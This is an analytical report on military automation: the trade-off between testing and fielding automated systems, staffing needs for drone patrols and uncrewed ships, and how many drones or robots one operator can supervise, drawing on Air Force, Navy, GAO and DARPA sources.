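Delaying automation can also kill people. Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved about one pilot a year since squadrons received it. It already had a failure-free test record four years earlier, so at that rate about four pilots could have died because of the wait. Some of that time was spent preparing the aircraft, so caution did not cause the whole delay. The decades of resistance before the tests probably led to more deaths, but the computers and terrain maps of the 1980s could not have delivered the same performance.

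Whether to delay fielding a system depends on how likely it is to be harmful and how much more a test would reveal. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of working well and saving ten lives a year, and a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw and causing 30 deaths a year. Fielding it now saves an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 lives a year. A year of testing that would reliably expose the flaw is clearly worthwhile, because it gives up those two lives but raises the average to 0.8 × 10 = 8 lives in every later year, since nobody would field a flawed system.

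If the system has a 98% chance of working well, fielding it at once saves an average of 9.2 lives a year, and testing it for a year first would raise this to only 9.8. About 9.2 lives would be lost during the year of testing, and saving an extra 0.6 a year would take about 15 years to make up for them. The case for waiting is even weaker if the armed forces or the airlines would quickly notice a flawed system and withdraw it.

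Hegseth's preference for speed is a version of this argument, but the argument is harder to apply to weapons. It is easy to count pilots saved from hitting the ground, but difficult to identify the soldiers a faster weapon would have protected or the civilians a slower review would have spared. A weapon's flaws may also go unnoticed for a long time, because its victims are on the other side and its operators may believe it hit the intended target. Missile defence is closest to the aviation case, since a missile that gets through is obvious and a late approval has the same effect as none. This may be why both Directive 3000.09 and the House bill make exceptions for it.

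Institutions can use a new system without giving it control, by running it alongside people and recording what it would have done. If a targeting aid and its human reviewers disagree in 200 cases out of 10,000, investigators can examine those 200 to find out whether the aid or the reviewers were right more often. They should also check a sample of the cases where the aid and the reviewers agreed, in case both relied on the same outdated record.

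## How many people does an unmanned aircraft or ship need?

Around 2010, the US Air Force needed about 170 to 200 people to keep one Predator or Reaper drone on station 24 hours a day. About ten of them were pilots who flew the main part of the mission. Most of the others repaired aircraft, studied the video or managed the operation, so automating the pilots' work could remove only a small share of the staff. The US Navy has found that when it shrinks a ship's crew, much of the work moves ashore.

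### The autonomy paradox

The "autonomy paradox" is the claim that systems built to need fewer operators need more people to support them. The claim appeared in Armed Forces Journal in October 2011, in response to forecasts that robots would replace soldiers. John Pike, director of the website GlobalSecurity.org, had predicted that the battlefield would have virtually no humans by the end of the century.

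The article's main example was the drone, which has no crew aboard but needs several shifts of operators, mechanics and intelligence analysts on the ground. It also cited Robin Murphy, a computer scientist who had studied search-and-rescue robots. In her view, robots always turn out less autonomous than their buyers planned, so there are too few arrangements for people to coordinate with them, and people have to compensate for the shortfall.

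The paradox could mean that a drone needs more people than the crewed aircraft it replaces, or only that it reduces staffing less than its buyers expected. The first claim requires a comparison with a crewed aircraft doing the same job, which the article doesn't include. Drones like the Predator are also a poor test of autonomy because, according to the article, human handlers still controlled the vast majority of the nearly 20,000 robots and remote-controlled vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. A Predator's staffing therefore mostly reflects remote control and constant surveillance, and a more autonomous aircraft might need fewer people.

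### The staff of one patrol

The Air Force measures drone staffing per combat air patrol (CAP), meaning one drone on station around the clock. Each patrol takes several aircraft because they have to fly home for fuel and repairs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Reaper Harvest* (2011) quotes General Philip Breedlove, who said in November 2010 that each patrol needed "about 180 to 200 people". He called staffing the unmanned aircraft the Air Force's "No. 1 manning problem".

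The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* lists the staff for one 24-hour patrol. They add up to 212 people, slightly more than Breedlove's estimate.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators, who control the cameras | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Video crew | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
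| Leadership | 39 |

Ten of the pilots and ten of the sensor operators fly the mission by satellite from a distant base. The other four pilots and four sensor operators appear to be the launch and recovery crew, who work near the runway. They launch the drone, hand control to the distant crew, and take it back for the landing.

The list leaves out some of the people who support several patrols at once. Clausen counts more than 30 Air Force career fields that contribute to the patrols (*Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*). They include weather forecasters, who matter because bad weather affects these drones more than it affects fighters or airliners.

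Suppose a patrol needs 180 people, ten of them pilots. Halving the number of pilots through automation would save five people, or 2.8% of the total, and removing all ten would save 5.6%. On The Guardian's figures, halving the maintenance staff would save about 18%, but better flight software would do little to achieve that.

The high-altitude Global Hawk takes off and lands by itself, and its operators control it with a keyboard and mouse, so it was more automated than the Predators and Reapers of the time. But a Global Hawk patrol needed about 260 people, compared with 170 for a Predator or Reaper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. About 160 of the 260 analysed images.

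An Air Force spokesman warned in the article that the two are not directly comparable, because the Global Hawk collects far more information. About 100 of its staff flew, maintained and managed the aircraft, and the other 160 analyzed images, so the larger total came from the amount of data. Halving the number of analysts would have saved 80 people, or 31% of the total. Software that sifts images could therefore save many more people than software that flies the aircraft, and some targeting staffs report such savings.

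### Why one post takes five people

A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, illness and training raise the number to about five if each person works 44 weeks a year, which provides 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours.

The Air Force assigned ten pilots to each patrol instead of five. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, explains that the number allows for leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education. Another crew must also fly the replacement drone to the patrol area while the first drone is still there. Crews still argued that ten was too few, and Norton mentions an Air Force study that reportedly supported their view. Global Hawk patrols had 15 pilots each, despite the aircraft's greater automation.

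By the same arithmetic, eliminating a post that must be filled day and night frees about five people, and adding one requires about five more. Halving the pilots on a patrol would free five people, but one additional video feed would take up all of them if an analyst had to watch it at all times.

### Where the work goes

A drone can stay airborne for 20 hours or more while crews on the ground change shifts. Commanders value this endurance and ask for more flights. More flying produces more video to watch, more wear on engines and more missions to plan and supervise.

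Demand grew much faster than the Air Force expected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, planners in 2003 were planning how to reach 24 patrols by 2010, but by January 2011 there were 50. The Predator and Reaper fleet took 14 years to fly its first million combat hours, and the Air Force expected the second million to take two and a half years.

Each flight could also produce more data. A Predator or Reaper originally sent back one video stream. Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras for watching a wide area, would let one aircraft send ten streams, and later versions up to 65. If every stream needed one analyst at all times, that would take five people per stream, or 50 for ten streams and 325 for 65. The Air Force could not staff it that way. Lieutenant General David Deptula, its former intelligence chief, said, "we can't just throw more people at it". The Air Force therefore wanted software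 to do some of the watching.

Total staff can therefore rise even when automation reduces the number of people each patrol needs. The Air Force flew 33 patrols in 2008 and 60 in 2015. At 180 people each, staffing would have grown from 5,940 to 10,800. If automation had cut each patrol's staff by a fifth over that time, the total would still have risen to 8,640. Economists call it a rebound effect when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper or more efficient. Automation would still have helped, because the Air Force would have flown 82% more patrols with 45% more people.

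The growth in demand also makes the autonomy paradox hard to test. Total staffing can rise by thousands while staffing per patrol falls, so critics and supporters can both cite accurate figures.

### Too few crews

The growth in patrols left the Air Force short of pilots and sensor operators. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the shortage.

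| | Authorised posts | People in them | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |

The number of pilots rose by 412 in four years, but authorised posts rose by 484. Some of the new posts were added to give crews regular periods away from combat, under a policy the Air Force approved in 2017. Drone units had been fighting continuously since 2007 without leaving their home bases, so the usual rules on rest between deployments did not cover them.

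Shortages also slowed training. GAO found that the main training unit based its number of instructor posts on a 49-day course from 2009, although the course had since grown to 83 days. The unit could not fill even those posts, so officials temporarily shortened the training. A crew shortage can therefore prolong itself, because experienced people flying combat missions are not available to teach their replacements.

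The Air Force offered drone pilots retention bonuses of up to $35,000 and monthly incentive pay of up to $1,000. By May 2024, officials reported that they had enough crews because of high retention, according to an update to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They also said they had enough instructors, since the number of crews needing training had changed. Unmanned aircraft therefore don't inevitably lead to crew shortages, although this one took many years to fix.

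During the shortage of drone pilots, reducing total staff by even a small percentage could have been very useful if the staff saved were pilots. Using five fewer pilots on each of 60 patrols would have freed 300, close to the 2019 shortfall of 332. This was part of the appeal of letting one pilot fly several drones. Pilots take longer to train than many of the other staff, so counting everyone equally can understate the value of automation.

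### Automatic take-off and landing

Reaper drones used to need a crew near the runway to fly take-offs and landings by hand over a direct radio link, because commands sent by satellite arrive after a delay. The delay is tolerable in level flight, but a pilot who corrects for a gust a second too late can crash on landing. With automatic take-off and landing, the aircraft makes these rapid corrections itself, so a crew thousands of kilometres away can supervise the whole flight.

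The 11th Attack Squadron in Nevada had specialised in teaching manual take-offs and landings. Its crews flew their last manual training flights on 22 May 2025 and entered combat on 13 October, after an 18-week conversion. According to O'Shea's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, the squadron now flies every phase of the mission by satellite, day and night. Crews used to learn the basics and then divide into specialities, but they now learn the whole job in one course.

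The squadron's director of operations, Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Kottraba, said, "From a manpower perspective, we got a lot bigger." The squadron moved from a limited training task to continuous operations, and even one continuous patrol would need about ten pilots and ten sensor operators at the usual ratio. Some of the new people came from other drone squadrons, so the squadron's growth does not mean that the Air Force needed more crews overall. The Air Force has not published a before-and-after count for the entire Reaper force.

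The Guardian's breakdown suggests that removing the four launch pilots and four launch sensor operators from each patrol would save eight of 212 people, or just under 4%. Across 60 patrols, that would be 480 people, half of them pilots. The true figure is probably lower, because one launch crew can serve several patrols from the same airfield. Mechanics would still have to refuel, arm and repair the aircraft wherever it lands.

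The automation removed a skilled task, and the Air Force used the people this freed to do more flying. Demand for the Reaper was rising, so cutting jobs would have meant turning down missions.

The US Army adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier, on the Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator. Norton says this reduced the number of launch and recovery operators the Army needed. A Gray Eagle company had about 128 soldiers, including maintainers, for 10 to 12 aircraft. If a patrol takes four aircraft, as in The Guardian's breakdown, a 12-aircraft company could sustain three patrols, with about 43 soldiers per patrol.

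That is far below the Air Force's figure, but much of the difference comes from who is counted and how long the unit has to keep operating, not from automation. The company's total leaves out analysts elsewhere who study the data. Army companies also deploy as a whole with the troops they support and have no spare crews to relieve them, while Air Force squadrons fly combat missions from home all year.

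### A warship with too few sailors

The US Navy planned to run the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, with a core crew of 40, plus separate teams for the helicopter and for specialised equipment such as mine-hunting gear. The frigates the ship was meant to replace had crews of about 200. Automation would monitor much of the machinery, and contractors would do much of the maintenance in port.

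The Navy raised the core crew to 50 before the first ship, USS Freedom, went to Singapore in 2013. GAO reported the following year that the sailors still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, compared with the Navy's standard of eight. The ship depended on contractors for maintenance, and some of them had to travel from the United States. GAO also found that the yearly cost of running each ship could approach or exceed that of larger ships with bigger crews.

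In 2016 the Navy reorganised the crews and set their size at about 70, not counting the helicopter team. Part of the increase came from counting equipment specialists who had previously belonged to separate teams. The Navy also dropped a plan for three crews to share two ships, and instead gave most ships two crews that would take turns.

The number of sailors per ship therefore grew more than the number aboard. Three core crews of 40 shared between two ships would have meant 60 sailors per ship, while two crews of 70 for each ship meant 140. The second crew lets a ship spend more time at sea, but the saving compared with a 200-person frigate is much smaller than it seems when counting only the sailors aboard.

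From 2003 to 2012, the Navy reduced crews across much of its surface fleet under a policy called "optimal manning". GAO found in 2017 that personnel costs had fallen, but that rising maintenance costs had offset the savings. Navy officials attributed the rise to smaller crews, longer deployments and other causes, so it is unclear how much the crew cuts contributed.

A crew large enough for a normal day can be too small for a fire, a flood or a week of breakdowns. Automation may help least in an emergency, when sailors have to carry hoses, seal compartments and repair damaged equipment. An uncrewed ship avoids some of this problem because there is no crew to save, but it also has nobody aboard to make repairs.

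### Ships built for no crew

DARPA has built a ship, Defiant, with no accommodation for people. Leaving out bunks, corridors, kitchens and life support can make a ship smaller and cheaper, and lets its designers shape the hull to suit the sea rather than a crew. DARPA's *NOMARS USX-1 Defiant By the numbers* (2026) gives a design goal of up to a year at sea without human intervention.

Defiant's published trials have been much shorter. In September 2025, it completed its first open-ocean voyage, covering more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, according to DARPA. It also took part in a refuelling test that used water instead of fuel, with nobody aboard Defiant at any point. In March 2026, it was testing improvements to its autonomy and control software off California (DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026)). These trials show that a ship can sail for several days with nobody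 aboard, but they don't show that it can run for a year untended.

Congress has concentrated on whether the engines will keep running. A 2021 law required engine systems to run for 720 hours (30 days) before the Navy could use them on large unmanned ships. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) announced the last of these tests. Wilson's *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* (2024) reported that six engine systems had passed with no human intervention.

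A law of December 2025, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), replaced that rule. Every contract for medium or large unmanned ships must include a 720-hour demonstration during which nobody maintains or repairs the propulsion or electrical systems. Until the test succeeds, the Navy may not accept the vessel and must hold back at least 20% of contract financing payments (10% for small businesses). The manufacturer may run the test on land, so passing it does not show that the ship can cope with waves or avoid collisions.

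TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* describes what the Navy asked of companies in 2026. Vessels must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, by day and night, and be able to keep operating without emitting radio signals. The Navy would also like them to carry out five days of planned manoeuvres without a communications link, but does not require it. Companies that first demonstrate their software on a substitute boat must repeat the full endurance test on the production vessel.

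The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed requiring unmanned ships to be able to operate by themselves when communications and navigation signals fail. Its summary does not specify for how many days. The combined bill keeps a section with the provision's title (U.S. House of Representatives), though the wording may have changed.

| Requirement or goal | Time untended | What has to work | Status |
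|---|---|---|---|
| Law of December 2025 | 720 hours | Propulsion and electrical systems | Compulsory before delivery |
| Navy's 2026 request to companies | 5 days | Planned manoeuvres without a communications link | Desired |
| House committee's draft | No period in the summary | Operation without communications or navigation signals | Similar section in the combined bill |
| Defiant | Up to a year | The whole ship | Design goal |

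A single successful 720-hour run can prove an average of only ten days between failures because, as with airliner systems, a failure-free run has to last about three times as long as the average it is meant to prove. An engine that failed every ten days on average would complete a 30-day voyage without a failure about one time in 20. The engines may be far more reliable, but proving it takes more runs. Proving an average of one year between failures would take three years of failure-free running, or one year on each of three ships.

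Fuel can also limit a voyage. The Navy's 2026 request requires a range of at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots. A ship travelling at that speed could need fuel after just over four days, and other ships' crews might have to provide it.

### The people ashore

An unmanned ship still needs people to plan its missions, monitor it, load its equipment and repair it in port. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told senators in April that using such vessels on a large scale requires personnel, training and infrastructure. The Navy intends to put them through the same cycle of maintenance, training and certification as the rest of the fleet. Neither official said how many people each vessel needs.

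The number of people needed per ship could vary widely, depending on how many ships one control centre can handle. A hypothetical centre with three posts staffed around the clock would need about 15 people, which is 15 per ship if it controls one ship and 1.5 per ship if it controls ten. The Navy's 2025 request to companies listed control of several vessels from one station as strongly desirable. Maintenance is harder to share because each additional ship adds another set of engines.

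Moving work to contractors could make the saving in personnel look larger than it is. The Navy is considering vessels that a company would own and operate for it. Such a vessel might need no sailors, but the company's staff would still operate and repair it, and the Navy would pay for them through the contract. The Littoral Combat Ship's small crew also depended partly on moving work to contractors.

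Congress and the Navy have disagreed about whether an unmanned ship should be able to carry people. The Navy's 2025 request for the Modular Attack Surface Craft listed room for eight people for up to 14 days as an optional feature on the two larger designs. People aboard could fix faults during trials or take over in a crowded harbour. The December 2025 law barred the Navy from ordering the first version of the craft unless it certified that the design had no support systems for a crew. The Navy has since cancelled the programme in favour of a new one for medium-sized vessels, and the ban names only the old programme.

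The Navy's new programme is already large enough to produce better evidence of how many people an unmanned vessel needs. In September 2026, the Navy chose three companies to build 30 medium unmanned vessels at around $40 million each (Ceder (2026), *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). A month later, one of its drone boats was on its first deployment (Seck (2026), *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Earlier drone-boat tests had software failures and collisions, which is a reason to count the people who recover and repair these vessels as well as those who control them.

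A House committee wants the Navy to work out how it will use unmanned vessels before it accepts them (Williams, 2026, *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*). The committee's draft would require the Navy to certify that it has developed plans for operating each vessel. If those plans included a full staffing estimate, Congress could later compare it with the number of people the vessels actually need.

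### Cost and danger

Total headcount is a poor basis for comparing a drone with a crewed aircraft unless both do the same amount of work. Suppose 180 people each work 40 hours a week to keep a drone on station for all 168 hours. That is 7,200 hours of work, or about 43 for each hour on station. If a crewed aircraft needed 100 people working the same hours but could cover 40 hours a week, each hour on station would take 100 hours of work. The drone would have the larger staff but use less than half as much labour per hour on station. The figures for the crewed aircraft are invented, but armed forces could make the same calculation with real ones.

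Some crewed aircraft also carry many people. According to Norton, an AC-130H gunship had a crew of 14, and an E-8C, which tracked ground vehicles by radar, had 21 to 34. At five people per post, keeping 21 seats filled around the clock would take 105 people, not counting mechanics. An E-8C's crew did some of the analysis in the air, so a fair comparison would count a drone's analysts as well as its pilots and sensor operators.

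In 2021, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Global Hawk cost less per flying hour than the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft. The advantage was smaller when the estimate included the cost of buying the aircraft, because the Air Force had lost a larger share of its Global Hawks in accidents. The two aircraft carry different equipment, so the estimate compares the cost of flying hours, not the value of what each aircraft finds.

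Cheaper training or cheaper staff can also lower costs while the number of jobs stays the same. Norton reports that basic training for a drone pilot cost about $70,000, compared with nearly $1.5 million for a fighter pilot. He calculated that the Air Force could save about $26 million over several years by using some government civilians in launch and recovery, and another $68 million by having civilians fly drones to and from their patrol areas.

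Remote control also changes where people work. Nobody is aboard the drone to be killed if an enemy shoots it down. Of the 212 people in The Guardian's breakdown, 149 (70%) can work far from the fighting. The other 63 are the launch crew and the 55 maintainers who appear to work alongside them. Automatic landing lets the launch crew stay away as well, but the maintainers still have to be near the runway.

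The Navy hopes for a similar benefit at sea. Gassler and Trinque told senators that the Navy could take more risk with medium unmanned vessels than with crewed frigates, which would handle missions that need people aboard. A commander could send an unmanned ship to scout waters within range of enemy missiles without risking a crew of 70, even if running it from shore took just as many people.

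## How many machines can one person supervise?

In daily operations, one crew usually controls one large military drone. In trials, a single pilot has flown four large drones at once, and a single operator has directed more than 100 small robots. The right number for a given job depends mostly on how long each machine can run unattended and how much attention it then needs. A person who can handle ten machines on an average day may manage only three or four when something goes wrong with all of them at once.

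### The basic calculation

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without performance dropping. The usual estimate, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed for ground robots in 2003, uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then takes to correct it or give it a new task.

Each machine therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the person for only IT of that. Dividing one by the other gives the number of machines the person can attend to in turn:

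*fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1*

If a drone flies well for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The person spends a minute on each drone and finishes with the tenth just as the first needs attention again.

That schedule leaves no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the same person could supervise seven drones.

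### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula also assumes that a machine gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added two kinds of waiting. A machine may have to queue while the person deals with another one, or the person may not have noticed that it needs help. The waiting time (WT) goes into the formula with the interaction time:

*fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1*

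In the example, one minute of waiting per cycle cuts the fan-out from 10 to 5.5 (9 ÷ 2 + 1). This short delay has a large effect because the interaction itself takes only a minute.

To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and most also had to arm and fire the weapons. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

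The time lost because operators had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds lost while drones queued for their attention. Typical lapses were leaving a drone circling after forgetting to fire its weapon and letting one fly into a threatened area.

The four groups of three people each used a different computer aid. One aid, called management by exception, fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Waiting times reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% even with this aid, and by as much as 67% across all four.

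A more helpful-looking aid highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. When plans changed often, operators became so absorbed in improving the future schedule that they overlooked current problems and could not control even their four drones effectively. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain, but operators lost a lot of time to unnoticed problems throughout.

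The revised formula gives a rough upper limit. It counts the time a drone waits for help as a loss of the operator's time, although the operator spends that time helping another drone. The time an operator spends unaware of a problem is more strictly a loss, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded it only when the operator was doing nothing else.

### When several machines need help together

Irregular requests make drones wait, even if the averages stay the same. In the first example, one person can handle ten drones without delay because their requests arrive exactly one minute apart. Suppose instead that requests arrive at random and some take longer to deal with than others, with the same averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute. Under the standard assumptions of queuing theory, each of the ten drones would wait about two minutes for attention, on average. With five drones, the average wait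 would be about half a minute.

The wait therefore depends on the number of drones, and the number a person can handle depends on the wait. Repeating the calculation with the revised formula until the two agree gives about six drones. This still assumes the person notices every problem immediately.

Requests for help are easier to handle when they arrive at random than when they arrive together, and a storm or a jammed radio link can affect every machine at once. If ten drones suddenly need a minute each from one person, the last one waits nine minutes. Suppose a drone is lost unless somebody starts to help it within three minutes. The person can start on one drone immediately and on others after one, two and three minutes, so four are saved and six are lost, even if the average workload that day was low.

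An operator may be able to supervise far fewer machines safely in an emergency than in ordinary work. Designers can narrow the gap by giving each machine something safe to do while it waits for the operator, such as circling or flying home. Waiting is harder to make safe when a drone is short of fuel, under attack or supporting soldiers under fire.

### One pilot, four Predators

In a 2005 US Air Force test of multi-aircraft control, one pilot flew four Predators. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator to run the cameras, so the test needed five people at the controls, compared with eight for four separate crews. This cut the number of pilots by 75%, but the number of people at the controls by only 37.5%.

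The Air Force was short of pilots, so even that was attractive. Slides in Deptula's (2009) *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* compare how many pilots 50 Reaper patrols would need under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Planned date | Pilots on patrol | Other pilots | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft per pilot | 2011 | 500 | 70 for aircraft flying to and from patrols | 570 | – |
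| Multi-aircraft control | 2012 | 250 | None | 250 | 56% |
| Multi-aircraft control for 25 patrols, automation for the other 25 | Not set | 125 | 25 to monitor the automated patrols | 150 | 74% |

The slide gives the last saving as 64%, but a drop from 570 to 150 is 74%. In the middle arrangement, each control station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit, with some spare capacity for busy periods. The Air Force was therefore not planning to give every pilot four drones on patrol.

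The slides support the idea with an example from a port. A conventional harbour had four operators for each crane, while an automated one had a single operator for six cranes, or 24 times as many per operator. But cranes are easier to supervise than drones, because a crane does much the same job all day, nobody is trying to destroy it, and its operator can usually stop it safely.

The planned change did not become normal practice. In a 2016 study of drone staffing, Norton still counted ten pilots for each patrol, the same number as in the first row. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising teams of machines, DARPA said in 2019 that military drones usually had at least one operator per vehicle.

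The savings did not arrive, but the reason is less clear. One likely reason is that the workload on a quiet patrol can rise suddenly. A pilot can watch two drones circle over two empty roads, but if troops below one of them come under attack, the pilot has to focus entirely on that drone and somebody else has to take the other.

Spare pilots could solve this, but they would reduce the saving. Suppose each drone on patrol needs a pilot's full attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least one drone in a pair will then need it 19% of the time, so on average about five of the 25 control stations will need a second pilot. Keeping ten spare pilots on duty to cover the peaks would take 100 people, because the Air Force's plan assigns ten pilots to each post. The saving would still be large, but it would fall from 320 pilots to 220.

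Busy spells alone therefore don't explain why the Air Force kept ten pilots per patrol, unless they were much more common than in this example or tended to coincide. The rapid growth in patrols probably contributed. A force already short of crews will struggle to spare them from combat missions to learn a new system, and commanders who want more patrols have a reason to prefer equipment that already works. The separate sensor operators also reduced the benefit of the new system.

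The idea of having one crew fly several aircraft has since returned. In December 2023, a US special operations crew flew three Reapers at the same time, reportedly for about 30 minutes. The flight was a useful test of the control station, but it may have been too short for two aircraft to need help at once.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small drones and wheeled robots in mock towns used for army training. Two teams built separate systems. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

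The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and could not see the real robots. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases. The commander started each phase with a signal, then added orders as information came in. A typical order was to inspect the outside of a building. Software chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could automatically take over.

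A single order gave work to many robots, so the interaction time per robot in the fan-out formula was very short. The robots could also work for several minutes without further instructions.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise around them. An algorithm used these signals to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, reached that level.

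Overload was concentrated in difficult periods. On the day invited visitors came to watch, the team launched as many robots as possible and kept them moving. The commander had rated their own stress at the maximum shortly before the start. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload. After the visitors left, the share fell to just under 5%.

The longest continuous overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing in strong winds and the team was restarting the system with simulated robots. The number of robots in the air had little to do with it. Later in the same shift, several drones of one type fell from the sky soon after launch. The display had stopped receiving the robots' positions, so the commander could not order the rest home until the connection was working again.

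Both commanders said that selecting individual robots was much harder than giving an order and letting the software choose. Some shifts used both real and simulated drones, and a commander had to select only the simulated ones because launching a real one could have endangered people nearby. The same commander recalled "flying blind" when the robots' reported positions were half a minute or more out of date.

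### What the hundred included

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, and the evidence supports that answer for a trained commander with cheap robots and a great deal of help.

On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Only 91 real ones were available, so at least 12 were simulated. The total of 103 includes every vehicle used during the shift, not just those moving at one moment. During the 35 busiest minutes, 74 real vehicles took part, many of them more than once. The team had hoped to bring at least 250 real vehicles to the exercise but had only 183 in its whole fleet, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023).

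Several other people worked on each mission. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field, and crews changed drone batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Somebody ran the software that passed orders to the robots. Mock enemies could disable drones, which a person then had to revive by walking through the launch area with a transmitter. The commander received instructions from a team leader and often had to stop to answer questions.

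Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report a higher number for the other OFFSET team in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. One user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The team had divided the human work into five roles after learning how much one person could handle. A commander planned the mission, an operator turned the plan into orders for the swarm, and a health engineer watched for faults and fixed them remotely. A field officer managed launches, repairs and safety with the help of a field crew.

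If one person filled each of the first four roles, there were about 44 robots per person, not counting the field crew. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures. Longer-lasting batteries would reduce that need, but the health engineer's work could grow with the size of the swarm.

The workload measurements also have gaps. Watching the display was one of the commander's main tasks, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. For visual workload, the researchers instead used an average from a computer model they had built for a person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, and stress probably distorted the estimates of physical effort. The two commanders were developers of the system who normally spent three to eight hours a week using its controls, so new operators might find the work harder.

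Identifying people and objects was easier than it would be in combat, because printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. A robot's camera could identify a tag much more easily than it could a person behind a window. The commander didn't have to watch video, because it had proved of little use over the available radio link in earlier exercises. Adams and colleagues expect that live video or less reliable identification would increase the workload.

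Most of the robots also cost less than $4,000. If a few out of 100 crash, the others can often finish the job, so a commander can leave a failing robot alone. A pilot responsible for three Reapers can't leave a failing one alone. Fan-out is defined relative to an acceptable level of performance, so a swarm of expendable robots can have a high fan-out partly because its users tolerate more losses.

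### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

A fighter pilot who directs drones must also fly their own aircraft. The US Air Force expects its planned drone wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to enter service around the end of the decade, and wants at least 500 by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, writes that it is still unclear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter.

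The ratio of drones to fighters does not determine how many drones each pilot directs. Four fighters could fly with eight drones, an average of two each, but one pilot could direct all eight while the other three concentrate on fighting. This arrangement would make the best use of a pilot with time to spare, but the group would need a way to hand over the drones if that pilot were attacked or shot down.

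In flights so far, each pilot has controlled only a few drones. The Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July 2025 that the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air-combat training scenario. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A, one of the new wingmen, for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave the drone high-level directives rather than steering it (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

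A month later, Shield AI's software let several of the drones fly in formation and carry out long-range air combat tactics, the first such flight according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Drones that can coordinate among themselves could make a pilot's job easier, because the pilot could give the group one order instead of directing each aircraft. These flights were too limited to show how many drones a busy pilot can handle.

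The fan-out formula illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each drone again runs for 9 minutes and needs 1 minute of attention, so it takes up 10% of the pilot's time. If flying and fighting in the pilot's own jet takes 40%, and the pilot should be busy for no more than 70%, the pilot has time for three drones. If the jet comes under attack and takes 70% or more, the pilot has no time for any. The drones would then have to operate without supervision when the pilot most needs their help.

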